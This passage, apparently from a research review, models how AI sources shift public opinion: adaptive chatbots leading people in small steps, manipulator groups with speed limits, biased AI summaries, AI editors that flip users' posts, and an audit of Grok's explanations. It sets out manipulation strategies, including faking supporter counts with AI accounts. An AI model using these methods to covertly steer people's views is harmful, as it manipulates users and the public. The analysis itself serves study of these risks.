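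The protection from disclosure could also be smaller, because all four experiments measured opinion immediately after one conversation or message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may become used to a disclosure they see repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's effect on opinion mostly fades within months, but none of the four experiments measured how long the protection lasts.

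If the protection did last, halving μ for everyone would halve the speed of the drift in Zheng and Porter's equation without changing its end point. If only half the people heeded the warning, the drift would slow by a quarter. Halving μ does change the end point if people move back toward their original opinions between messages. Someone who keeps 84% of their shift each week and hears one message a week can move at most about 25% of the way to the source when μ is 0.05, and about 14% when μ is 0.025.

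In a population with a sharp cut-off, a warning could even help a source whose messages, like those in Gargiulo and colleagues' model, are forceful enough to create opposition. A warning that halved the force of each message could keep people in the middle in touch with those at the far end for longer, giving the source time to win more of them over.

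## Sources that adapt to their audience

In a bounded-confidence model, people ignore messages too far from their own opinion, but a source that can change its position could still persuade them. A person at 0.30 with a confidence bound of 0.2 ignores every message at 0.90, however often it arrives. The same person responds to a message at 0.49, so the source could start there and lead the person upward. In the voter model, a single contact can convert anyone, so a source would gain nothing by starting close to a person's opinion.

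An adaptive source changes its messages in response to its audience's opinions or reactions, as a chatbot can with every reply. In their comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

### Small steps toward a distant goal

Suppose a source is trying to move the person's opinion from 0.30 to 0.90, and each message within range moves that opinion halfway to the message's position (μ = 0.5). The source places each message 0.19 ahead of the person's current opinion, just inside the bound, until 0.90 is within range. It then repeats 0.90.

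| Exposure | Position of the message | Person's opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.395 |
| 2 | 0.585 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.585 |
| 4 | 0.775 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.775 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.838 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.869 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.884 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.892 |

Nine exposures bring the person to about 0.89, whereas nine messages at 0.90 would have had no effect. Weaker messages also work but take more exposures, about 100 when μ = 0.05.

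The small steps are necessary only because of the cut-off. If people responded to messages at any distance from their own opinion, a fixed message at 0.90 would bring this person to 0.89 in six exposures.

The source also has to estimate the person's opinion, and aiming 0.19 ahead leaves almost no margin for error. Suppose the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. A message aimed 0.19 ahead then falls out of range 45% of the time, and the average shift drops from 0.095 to 0.04. Aiming only 0.10 ahead keeps every message within range and gives an average shift of 0.05, the largest the source can achieve. It then takes about eight exposures instead of five to bring 0.90 within range.

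An ignored message only wastes time, unless people's bounds shrink after it, as in the model of Li and colleagues.

Friends whose opinions haven't moved can stop the process. Suppose the person talks with a different friend after every message, and each friend is still at 0.30. The first message moves the person to 0.395, and the first conversation brings them back to about 0.35. Conversations move the person back more as the gap widens. Eventually each message moves them to 0.49 and each conversation returns them to 0.395. If two messages arrive between conversations, however, the fourth message moves the person to 0.585, too far from the friends for either side to influence the other.

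The source has then persuaded one person but can no longer reach the friends through that person, a problem a fixed broadcaster can also create by sending too many messages. The source could avoid this by sending the friends suitable messages too. If it can reach only one member of a group of ten, it could instead wait after each message until the group has discussed it and reached agreement. The whole group then moves a tenth as far per message, so bringing 0.90 within range takes 43 messages instead of five.

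### The speed limit for keeping followers

A source can lead people without measuring their opinions if it starts within range of those opinions and moves slowly enough. Researchers have worked out how slowly it must move in the Hegselmann–Krause model, where everyone averages all opinions within range of their own.

Khateri, Pourgholi and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Stubborn Agents on Bounded Confidence Opinion Dynamic systems*, studied a minority that ignores everyone else and gradually changes its own opinion. Bautista (2025), in *Opinion dynamics in bounded confidence models with manipulative agents*, calls the members of such a group manipulators. Suppose K manipulators share one opinion, and N ordinary people share another within range of it. Each round of averaging closes a share K/(K + N) of the gap, and then the manipulators move ahead again:

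new gap = N/(K + N) × old gap + speed

The gap settles at speed × (K + N)/K. It stays within ε, so that the manipulators keep their followers, as long as

speed ≤ Kε/(K + N)

With 10 manipulators, 100 ordinary people and ε = 0.2, the limit is about 0.018 per round. The manipulators' share of the population, K/(K + N), has the same role here as μ in the one-person example.

Khateri and colleagues showed that a minority that stays below this speed can bring everyone to any opinion it chooses. If its target is in the upper half of the scale, the minority starts at the lowest opinion in the population, moves up to the highest, gathering everyone on the way, and then leads them back to the target. It loses no followers during the first stage because it gathers the people with the lowest opinions first, leaving no one behind to pull the others back. With the numbers above, the two stages take at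 most about 83 rounds.

A group that moves faster than the speed limit loses people as its following grows, because the limit has N in its denominator. Bautista simulated 8 manipulators moving past 100 people across most of the scale, with a narrow bound equivalent to 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Rounds taken to cross | Speed per round | Most followers the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.0125 | 24 |
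| 140 | 0.0063 | 56 |
| 210 | 0.0042 | 88 |

People whom the manipulators lose stay where they were at that moment, so even a hurried campaign can shift them part of the way.

Bautista compares this process to a shift in the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable. In one example, 100 people started with opinions between 0.2 and 0.8, again with a bound of 0.05, and the manipulators moved from 0.2 to 1.0 in 80 rounds. With 10 manipulators, the final opinions ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. With 15, they ranged from about 0.57 to 1.0, and 21 people ended at 1.0. A fixed message at 1.0 would have influenced nobody at first, because the nearest person was 0.2 away.

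The strategy also worked when people met one contact at a time, as in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, but it took longer. Groups had little effect if they had fewer than about 8 manipulators or crossed the scale in fewer than about 300 rounds. Larger, slower groups usually brought everyone to the manipulators' opinion.

Manipulators who move too fast do worse if people are repelled by opinions outside their bound. In a version of the model with repulsion and 100 people, at least 100 manipulators moved across the opinion scale in 50 rounds or fewer. They ended near the top, but the average opinion could fall as low as 0.15. Experiments have found only weak evidence of such repulsion, so this result may matter little in practice.

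Khateri and colleagues also looked for defences. One was to have people's bounds shrink over time, which lowers the speed limit but makes the population more likely to split. They preferred a rule under which people listen only to opinions at least as widely held as their own. Under this rule, a small stubborn group has great difficulty moving a majority once it has formed. The defence relies on an accurate count of supporters, which an operator with thousands of AI accounts could falsify.

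In both papers, the modeller sets the manipulators' path in advance, and that one path has to suit everyone. A chatbot that talks with each person separately could set a different pace for each. A larger population would then slow the chatbot only to the extent that people pull each other's opinions back.

### Chatbots that give way to their users

A source that reacts to its audience can also move toward the audience's views. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 266 Americans to consider everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated for at least ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to take the opposite side. For one of these groups, the researchers also gave the chatbot each participant's background, general attitudes and reasons for their opinion. A control group read a fixed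 statement against their view.

After the debate, the researchers asked both the participant and the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to rate how much they agreed with the proposal. The chatbot's rating took the whole conversation into account. The table shows average changes in either direction on a five-point scale.

| Group | Change in participant's rating | Change in chatbot's rating | Gap before | Gap after |
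|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 1.65 |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that participants' opinions barely shifted, because those who debated changed their ratings only slightly more than the control group did. That comparison understates the chatbot's persuasiveness, because people in the control group had also read an argument against their own views, and the measure counts shifts away from the chatbot's position as well as toward it.

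The gap between the ratings is more informative. It shrank by 1.75 points in the standard group. The chatbot's movement can explain at most 1.19 points, so the participants must have moved toward the chatbot by at least 0.56 points on average, or 16% of the initial gap. This is about the same percentage as in the open conversation about basic income that Velez and colleagues tested.

The chatbot nevertheless moved further than the participants, usually toward a neutral position rather than all the way to their side. Its movement accounted for most of the narrowing of the gap in 89 of the 166 debates, and the participant's movement accounted for most of it in 36. Participants noticed only part of this movement. When they appealed to emotion, told a personal story or argued step by step, the chatbot shifted its position in about 40% of its next replies.

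A model can represent this as two sides compromising at different rates. If the chatbot moves twice as far as the person does, a person at 0.30 and a chatbot at 0.90 would meet at 0.50. The person will move further if the chatbot starts its next conversation at 0.90 again, but will stay at 0.50 if the chatbot remembers the compromise and starts there. Over several conversations, the chatbot's memory could matter more than its persuasiveness in any one of them.

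### Recommenders that learn from opinions they helped form

Some adaptive sources have no position to promote. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled a news service that wants only clicks. It shows one user a series of articles, each of which takes one of two opposing positions, a = +1 or a = −1. The user's opinion, o, lies between −1 and 1, and after each article

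o becomes αo₀ + βo + γa

Here o₀ is the user's initial opinion, and the three weights add up to 1. As in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the user never entirely gives up their original view. The headline influences the user whether or not they click, and the chance of a click is (1 + oa)/2. A user at 0.1 therefore clicks on 55% of positive articles and 45% of negative ones.

The service usually shows the position with the higher click rate so far, but with probability r it shows the other one. If it settles on positive articles, the user's average opinion in the long run is

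(αo₀ + γ(1 − 2r))/(α + γ)

The table applies this to a user who starts at 0.1 and gives equal weight to their original view and to each new article (α = γ).

| How often the service shows the less popular side | User's average opinion | Articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no personalisation) | 0.05 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.25 | 55% |
| 10% | 0.45 | 68% |

The service gets more clicks as the user becomes more extreme, although it has no data on opinions and is not designed to change them. Rossi and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations, where adding randomness kept opinions more moderate but made the recommendations less effective.

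This user's opinion can also move the other way if the first few clicks happen to favour negative articles. The service then shows mostly those, and the user's opinion falls to an average of −0.35. At that point they click on 67.5% of negative articles and 32.5% of positive ones. An engineer who looked at the click data would conclude that the service had correctly identified the user's preference, although the service had created that preference.

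The model leaves out friends who might moderate the user's opinion. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes it as one of the first models of the full loop and notes that it has just one user and a simple recommender. The model also offers only two positions, both extreme, so any personalised selection moves the user toward an extreme.

A chatbot that has learned to please its users could instead repeat what each of them already thinks. In the bounded-confidence equations, a message that matches a person's opinion doesn't change it. But if conversations with the chatbot replace some conversations with friends, they slow down every other influence on the person. A population using such chatbots would take longer to reach agreement.

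### Summaries of public opinion

An AI-written summary of an online debate is a source whose position depends on its readers. *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (Araújo, 2026) analyses what happens when such a summary misrepresents the size of each side.

Suppose people form two camps a distance Δ apart, and a share q of them belong to the upper camp. A summary reports this share as q̂. People give the summary a weight λ and other people's opinions the remaining 1 − λ. If the average position in the summary is close enough to attract both camps, the population's true average moves at a speed of

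λ(q̂ − q)Δ

Contacts between people again leave the average opinion unchanged, so only the summary can change it. The summary's average differs from the true average by (q̂ − q)Δ.

For example, if the camps are at 0.25 and 0.75, with 70% of people in the upper one, the true average is 0.60. A summary that presents the debate as evenly balanced puts the average at 0.50. If λ is 2/7, the population's average falls by about 0.029 per unit of time, toward the minority. A summary that exaggerated the majority would raise the average.

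A fixed source at 0.50 would stop pulling the average down once the average reached 0.50, but the summary moves down with the population and stays 0.10 below the true average, so the drift continues for as long as the camps stay apart. In Araújo's model, they can stay apart because people with very different opinions repel each other. If repulsion is 0.4 times as strong as attraction, it balances the summary's pull when λ is 2/7. The camps come together if λ is higher and move further apart if it is lower.

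The effect is smaller without repulsion. If people ignored opinions more than 0.3 from their own, the summary would draw the two camps together, and the drift would end when they met. Under the same equations, their final opinion would be about 0.54, compared with 0.60 under an accurate summary.

Unlike a consistent bias, random errors largely cancel out across a population if they are independent from person to person. Suppose λ is 0.1, each summary is typically off by 0.05, and a new one appears in every unit of time. If everyone reads the same summaries, the errors typically shift the average opinion by 0.05 over 100 units of time. If 10,000 people each receive their own summaries with independent errors, the shift is only about 0.0005. Personalisation could therefore protect a population from random mistakes, but it would not help if one AI model wrote all the summaries and made the same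 mistake in each.

Araújo cites evidence that several AI summarisers exaggerate the majority view and underrepresent minority opinions, so a shared bias is plausible. But nobody has fitted the model to data on how readers respond, and the speed of any real drift is unknown.

### Do personalised messages persuade people more?

Experiments have found that personalising AI messages has a much smaller effect than the equations suggest it could. In the largest set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The 76,977 British adults who took part rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation.

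The researchers tried three ways of personalising the arguments. They told the AI the participant's initial rating and reasons, trained it on earlier conversations that included personal details, or used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

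| Change to the AI or its messages | Additional shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to emphasise facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-source AI models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word text | 2.94 (GPT-4o) and 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |

The AI moved opinion by 8.3 points with only a basic instruction to be persuasive. Personalisation therefore raised μ by about 5%, for instance from 0.20 to 0.21. The smaller experiment by Jiang and colleagues didn't show a clear benefit either. Six participants swapped sides with the personalised chatbot through their own large shifts, compared with one in the standard group, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

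The 0.43-point figure may understate the value of adaptation, because even the AI without personal information could respond to the participant's replies. These responses may explain some of the advantage of a conversation over a fixed text. However, the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and probably contained more information than the text. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. If the claims caused this increase, 10 to 12 extra claims would explain the whole advantage.

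These experiments also tested a different kind of adaptation from the one in the equations. The AI could choose different arguments for each person, but it had to argue for its assigned position throughout. In the models, that changes μ but keeps S fixed. A source that leads someone from 0.30 to 0.90 in small steps has to change S, and none of these experiments tested that.

### Small steps with real people

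Evidence on how people respond suggests that small steps would usually be a poor strategy. The Dutch students studied by Takács and colleagues moved about a fifth of the way toward another opinion, even a distant one. At that rate, a message at 0.90 moves a person at 0.30 by 0.12, while a message 0.19 ahead moves them by only about 0.04. Moving the person past 0.70 takes five messages at 0.90 or eleven small steps.

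The adaptive source compares less favorably when persuasion fades between messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that between 36% and 42% of the AI's effect remained after a month. This is equivalent to keeping about 80% each week, close to the 84% in the social-media pilot by Velez and colleagues. Suppose a person hears one message a week, moves a fifth of the way toward it each time, and keeps 84% of their total shift from one week to the next. A source that stays 0.19 ahead of them can then move them from 0.30 to about 0.54 at most, compared with about 0.67 for a source that repeats 0.90.

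Adaptation therefore seems to matter less for real audiences than it does in models with a sharp cut-off. In those models, adapting can take a source from no influence over a person to almost complete influence. Most people already respond to distant messages, so a source can have some influence on them without adapting.

Small steps could still help a source keep its audience when people aren't being paid to stay in a study. A person at 0.30 might close a chatbot that argued for 0.90 but keep using one that started at 0.49. The source could then deliver more messages, without each message being more persuasive. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that states its final position immediately or one that approaches it over several weeks, let them quit at any time, and compare the opinions of everyone assigned to each chatbot, including those who quit.

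## AI that rewrites what people say to each other

An AI system can influence a population by editing or explaining the posts people write for each other, without sending any messages of its own. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool that improved users' posts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that the company removed it in July 2026 and replaced it with a proofreader meant to preserve the writer's voice. X has an "Explain this post" button, which shows readers context written by the chatbot Grok. A bias in such a system can reach people who never asked an AI for its view.

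### How language models change a post

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured this bias in nine language models. On 13 contested topics, they asked the models to improve tweets and to turn one-sentence arguments into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with examples that people had labelled.

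On most topics, the edits shifted the scores in a consistent direction. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, made tweets more favourable on five of the six topics tested and less favourable on atheism. Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded rewrites that switched sides from this analysis, because users would be unlikely to publish them, and counted them separately. The table compares Gemma with GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

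| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | GPT: against to in favour | GPT: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 1.6% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

The classifiers make mistakes, but random mistakes would produce switches in both directions, not 61% in one and 0.4% in the other. More worryingly, they respond to tone as well as opinion. One person joked about being scared of becoming a vicar, and the edited version scored much lower on support for atheism, although neither text took a position on it. But some switches are plainly real. A sarcastic tweet about melting ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, became an alarmed post with a hashtag for climate action.

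To check their scores, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views. Its edits shifted in the expected directions, so the scores do reflect political content. A model's stated opinions predict its edits less reliably. The two were only moderately correlated (0.41), and on atheism the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to make people's posts less favourable.

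Writers who could correct the bias before publishing may not do so. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals and then edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know about the AI rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the writers had used it. In a follow-up, instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance reduced this effect only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

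### An AI editor in the Friedkin–Johnsen model

To work out what such edits would do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which keeps people partly tied to their starting opinions. In each round,

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of contacts' opinions

Here λ is a person's attachment to their starting opinion, whereas in Araújo's model it is the weight of a summary. Some papers, such as *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025), use susceptibility (1 − λ) instead. Someone with a λ of 0.3 who started at 0.20 and whose contacts average 0.60 moves to 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.60, or 0.48. If the contacts' opinions never change, this person stays at 0.48 and never reaches 0.60.

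Tsirtsis and colleagues then placed an AI between the writer and the reader. When a contact holds opinion x, the reader sees

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The AI leaves an opinion at the neutral point, ν, unchanged and pulls every other opinion toward ν. The pull is stronger when m is smaller. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, a post by someone at 0.20 reads as if its author were at 0.30, and a post by someone at 0.90 reads as if its author were at 0.86.

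Putting f(x) into the rule for a new opinion splits the contacts' influence into two parts:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ)m × average of contacts' opinions + (1 − λ)(1 − m) × ν

The last term acts like an additional contact who always holds opinion ν, which Tsirtsis and colleagues call an "invisible neighbor". With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, a person's starting opinion has a weight of 0.30, their real contacts have 0.56 and the AI has 0.14. So 1 − m corresponds to the exposure share, p, of a fixed source at ν. But avoiding this source, unlike an ordinary one, would require people to ignore their friends' posts.

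### Why a small bias can grow

Suppose everyone's posts pass through the AI once, and people take no account of each other's opinions. If the average starting opinion is a₀, the average shifts by

one-off bias = (1 − m)(ν − a₀)

With social influence, readers move toward the edited posts, then write posts of their own, which the AI edits again. The final effect has a simple formula if three conditions hold:

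- Everyone has the same λ.
- The AI edits everyone's posts, using the same linear formula.
- Each person has as much influence on others, in total, as others have on them. This is true, for example, when friends influence each other equally.

Under the third condition, averaging over everybody's contacts gives the population's own average, a. Once opinions have settled,

a = λa₀ + (1 − λ)(ma + (1 − m)ν)

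Solving for a and subtracting a₀ gives

a − a₀ = one-off bias × (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The fraction on the right is the amplification factor. Without the AI, m is 1 and the average stays at a₀. The table applies the formula to a population with an average of 0.40 and an AI with a neutral point of 0.70.

| Attachment (λ) | m | One-off bias | Amplification factor | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
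| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 1.6 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 4.7 | 0.142 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 8.3 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.035 |

In the second case, each edit is half as strong as in the first, but the population ends up moving further because people are less attached to where they started. In the third case, the factor is large but the effect is small, because the AI hardly changes anything. In the last case, the final shift is smaller than the one-off bias. Amplification requires m(1 − λ) > λ, which is impossible if λ is 0.5 or more.

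The effect builds up gradually. In the first case, the average moves by 0.042 in the first round, less than the one-off bias, because people keep part of their starting opinion. The average reaches 90% of its final shift in about four rounds in the first case and about eleven in the second.

In this model, the AI edits what its users post without directly changing their opinions, so it also affects people who read those posts but never use the AI. If 60% of people used it in the first case, and they were typical of the population, the average opinion would shift by about 0.066 instead of 0.095. Non-users would move as far as users, because both groups read the same mix of edited and unedited posts.

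The linear formula conflicts with one of Röttger and colleagues' findings. An AI that pulls everyone toward a neutral point makes strong supporters above that point look milder, but readers in their experiment found AI-assisted writers more extreme. Edits that push opinions away from the midpoint would correspond to an m above 1, which Tsirtsis and colleagues exclude from the linear model. The equation still works if m(1 − λ) is below 1 and nobody reaches the end of the scale. With m = 1.1, ν = 0.5 and λ = 0.3, a population's average would move from 0.60 to 0.63. An evenly divided population would keep its average, but if people mostly read posts from their own side, the two sides would end up further apart than without the AI.

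### Simulations on real networks

For real edits, f is not linear, and influence on social media is rarely equal in both directions. So Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a Twitter network of 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower connections. They estimated f for each topic from Gemma's edits and applied it to the posts of a randomly chosen share of users.

In one set of simulations on abortion, the average user started out opposed to it and stayed so without the AI. As the share of AI users rose, the long-run average became more favourable, matching the bias of the AI's edits. The effect was largest when people were weakly attached to their starting opinions, and when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the slightly smaller side. With 60% of people using the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

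That figure is the largest in a range of settings, not a typical result. In the linear formula, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so 8.9 would require a λ of about 0.1 or less. But this network doesn't meet the formula's conditions, and a ratio can also be high because the one-off bias is close to zero.

In the Twitter simulations, the average opinion settled, but some users' opinions never did. Network structure matters in bounded-confidence models because people with few contacts can lose touch with everyone else. Nobody loses touch in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but structure still matters because a widely followed account that uses the AI changes what many people read.

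The network and the edits in these simulations came from real data. Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed everything else, including the users' starting opinions, how attached users were to those opinions, the 60% share and the rule by which users influence each other. They measured changes in text but not in anyone's opinion, and they list a large study on a real platform as future work.

Röttger and colleagues tested whether edited text persuades readers more. Among 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinion by 1.41 points more than the same writers' own paragraphs. The advantage was 2.87 points when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and undetectable when it had changed this little. An AI editor may therefore increase the weight readers give to a post as well as shift the position it expresses, but the transformation f represents only the shift in position. The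 model also keeps writers' starting opinions fixed, but Tsirtsis and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated AI affected the writers' own views.

### Comparison with an outside broadcaster

An ordinary broadcaster can produce the same kind of amplification. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) connects everyone in a network to one of two media outlets with fixed opinions, one above and one below the population's average. In this version of the model, a person's starting opinion has the same weight as one contact's opinion, so it has little influence on people with many contacts.

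Suppose everyone has 44 contacts and follows the same outlet, whose weight is a tenth of everything else combined. The outlet then has 9% of the total weight, and each person's starting opinion has 2%. Out and colleagues' formula implies that the average opinion moves 9/(9 + 2), or 82%, of the way to the outlet's. The AI editor follows the same rule. With weights of 0.14 for the AI and 0.30 for the starting opinion, the average moves 0.14/0.44, or 32%, of the way to ν. In both cases, the shift depends on the weight of the outside influence relative to that of the starting opinion. The weight of other people drops out because their conversations only pass opinions around.

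The two outlets' effects cancel out if they have equal audiences and everyone has the same number of contacts. If one outlet reaches more people, it gains only a limited advantage at first. Out and colleagues then repeat the process, using people's latest opinions as their new starting opinions and repositioning both outlets around the new average. With 60% of people following the upper outlet, the outlets 20% above and below the average, and the other numbers unchanged, the average moves from 0.50 to about 0.52 in the first period. After 16 periods, the upper outlet has reached the end of the scale and the average is above 0.8. An AI editor with a fixed ν can't push the average past ν, however many times the process repeats.

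On real Facebook and Wikipedia networks, where people have unequal numbers of contacts, even an exact split of the audience didn't keep the average opinion balanced. Over repeated periods, it moved to one end of the scale or the other, depending on the run. Rival AI editors might not balance each other either, because the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested had largely similar biases.

Out and colleagues also showed that an outlet has almost no effect if it updates its opinion like everybody else. In a network of 4,039 people with an average opinion of 0.50, an outlet that starts 20% higher could raise the average by at most 0.00015. An AI editor would similarly lose its influence if ν always matched its users' current average. Even if a chatbot gives way to its user in conversation, its ν may not match that average when it edits, because ν depends on how it changes the text.

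### What a confidence bound would change

The Friedkin–Johnsen model has no confidence bound, so people respond to every contact, and more strongly to those whose opinions are further from their own. In a bounded-confidence version, readers would ignore any post whose edited position was more than ε from their own opinion, so the edit could determine who influences whom.

Suppose two people hold opinions of 0.30 and 0.52, with ε = 0.2, μ = 0.5 and the same AI as before (m = 0.8, ν = 0.7). Without the AI, they are 0.22 apart, more than ε, so they ignore each other. With it, the lower person's post reads as 0.38, close enough that the upper person moves down to 0.45. The upper person's post reads as about 0.56, even further from the lower person, who doesn't move. The pair's average falls from 0.41 to 0.375, even though the AI makes every post below 0.70 more favourable.

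The result is different for a group that already agrees. Members of a camp at 0.10 may ignore a broadcaster at 0.70, but they still read each other's posts, which the AI makes look like 0.22. Because 0.22 is well within range, the members move to 0.16, and their next posts appear a little higher again. After ten contacts each, they are at about 0.49. A sharp cut-off protects this camp from a distant broadcaster but not from an AI editor, which moves opinions in small steps as an adaptive source would, but without needing information about anyone's opinion. If the members also had a λ of 0.3, they would stop at about 0.29.

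This works only if the edits are small. If the AI moved a post from 0.10 to 0.90, the writer's own camp would ignore it. The experiments on individuals offer little support for a sharp cut-off, so readers might respond to the post after all, but the writer would probably notice the change before publishing it.

### Grok's explanations on X

An AI that explains posts can also change how readers understand them, and the platform controls the AI's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited X's "Explain this post" feature using 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. They ran X's published instructions on a Grok model five times per post. This produced 1,170 statements, three per run, and another AI model classified their stance.

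For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated runs on the same posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (credible interval 9 to 38).

They then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. One was "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." Including it widened the gap in support by 20 points, and the gap that remained without it was not statistically significant. In the model's terms, X could change ν by editing one line of the instructions.

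The posts were from 2016 and covered a single issue, so the result may not apply to current debates or other topics. The audit also didn't check whether the statements were true. In the examples given to the classifying model, some factual claims, such as one about when a fetus can feel pain, were labeled as taking a side. Grok could therefore have produced this imbalance by selecting accurate facts that favored one side.

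The audit also did not test whether the explanations influence readers, but there is related evidence from web searches. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 participants, people who saw an AI summary above or among their search results reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than people who saw none.

Grok already comments on far more posts than Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok answered 30,390 questions about them, while only 968 of the posts displayed a note. Users typed these questions rather than clicking the "Explain this post" button, so the counts don't show what share of what people read on X comes with an explanation from the button. A modeller would need that share to estimate the button's effect on opinion.

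## Tests on simulated populations of language-model agents

Opinion-dynamics models reduce every message to a number, so they leave out what people write to each other. Some researchers now simulate populations with language models instead. Each member, called an agent, is a copy of a language model with an assigned opinion. The agents read each other's arguments and reply in ordinary text, and the researchers measure their opinions after each round.

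These simulations are also much easier to run than experiments on whole human populations. Velez and colleagues needed 3,160 participants and twelve weeks to test one covert campaign, and they could not follow its effects on the participants' friends. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of 30 agents took 30 to 40 minutes. Simulation results apply to people only if the agents change their minds the way people do.

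### Which rules describe the agents

Probine and colleagues tested which parts of the classical models are needed to predict the agents' opinions. They used three small language models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) and three topics: climate change, vaccines and gun control. Each agent started with one of five opinions and read up to ten posts from its contacts before writing its own. Software then scored each post by comparing it with a text for the statement and a text against it. The main equation was

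new opinion = λ_self × current opinion + λ_neigh × contacts' average + λ₀ × starting opinion + λ_b × b

The four weights add up to 1, and b is a single opinion that all the agents drift toward. Without the last two terms, this is DeGroot's averaging model. Adding the starting opinion gives the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Some versions also gave more weight to contacts whose opinions were closer to the agent's own.

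For each combination of language model and topic, Probine and colleagues fitted the weights to 24 runs of about ten rounds and tested them on eight new runs. Adding b cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Including the starting opinion hardly helped, and its weight never exceeded 0.04. Giving extra weight to similar opinions reduced the error by at most about 15% when b was left out, and by almost nothing when b was included.

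The weight of b ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 and was larger than the contacts' weight in all nine combinations. In several combinations, the best predictions came from an equation in which agents ignored each other completely.

This drift is strong under Llama's fitted weights for the statement that humans cause climate change. On the 0-to-1 scale, a population that starts with an average opinion of 0.25 ends at about 0.80, while one that starts at 0.75 ends at about 0.83. Both populations are close to their final averages after ten rounds.

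The equation predicted the average opinion much better than the spread of opinions, and including b did not improve its predictions of the spread. This is a serious limitation for predicting whether a population will split into clusters. Probine and colleagues also tested only a gradual decline in influence with distance, not a cut-off at ε, and the equation fitted their data almost equally well whether the decline was weak or strong. They cite earlier work that reached different conclusions, including one study in which the Hegselmann–Krause model described single steps well.

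In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) concluded that their agents showed "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement". An earlier version of the study, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), describes 140 agents, any two of whom could meet. They debated whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part, a question with no scientific answer. In each encounter, one agent argued for its opinion. The other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, and its own opinion moved by at most one point on a seven-point scale.

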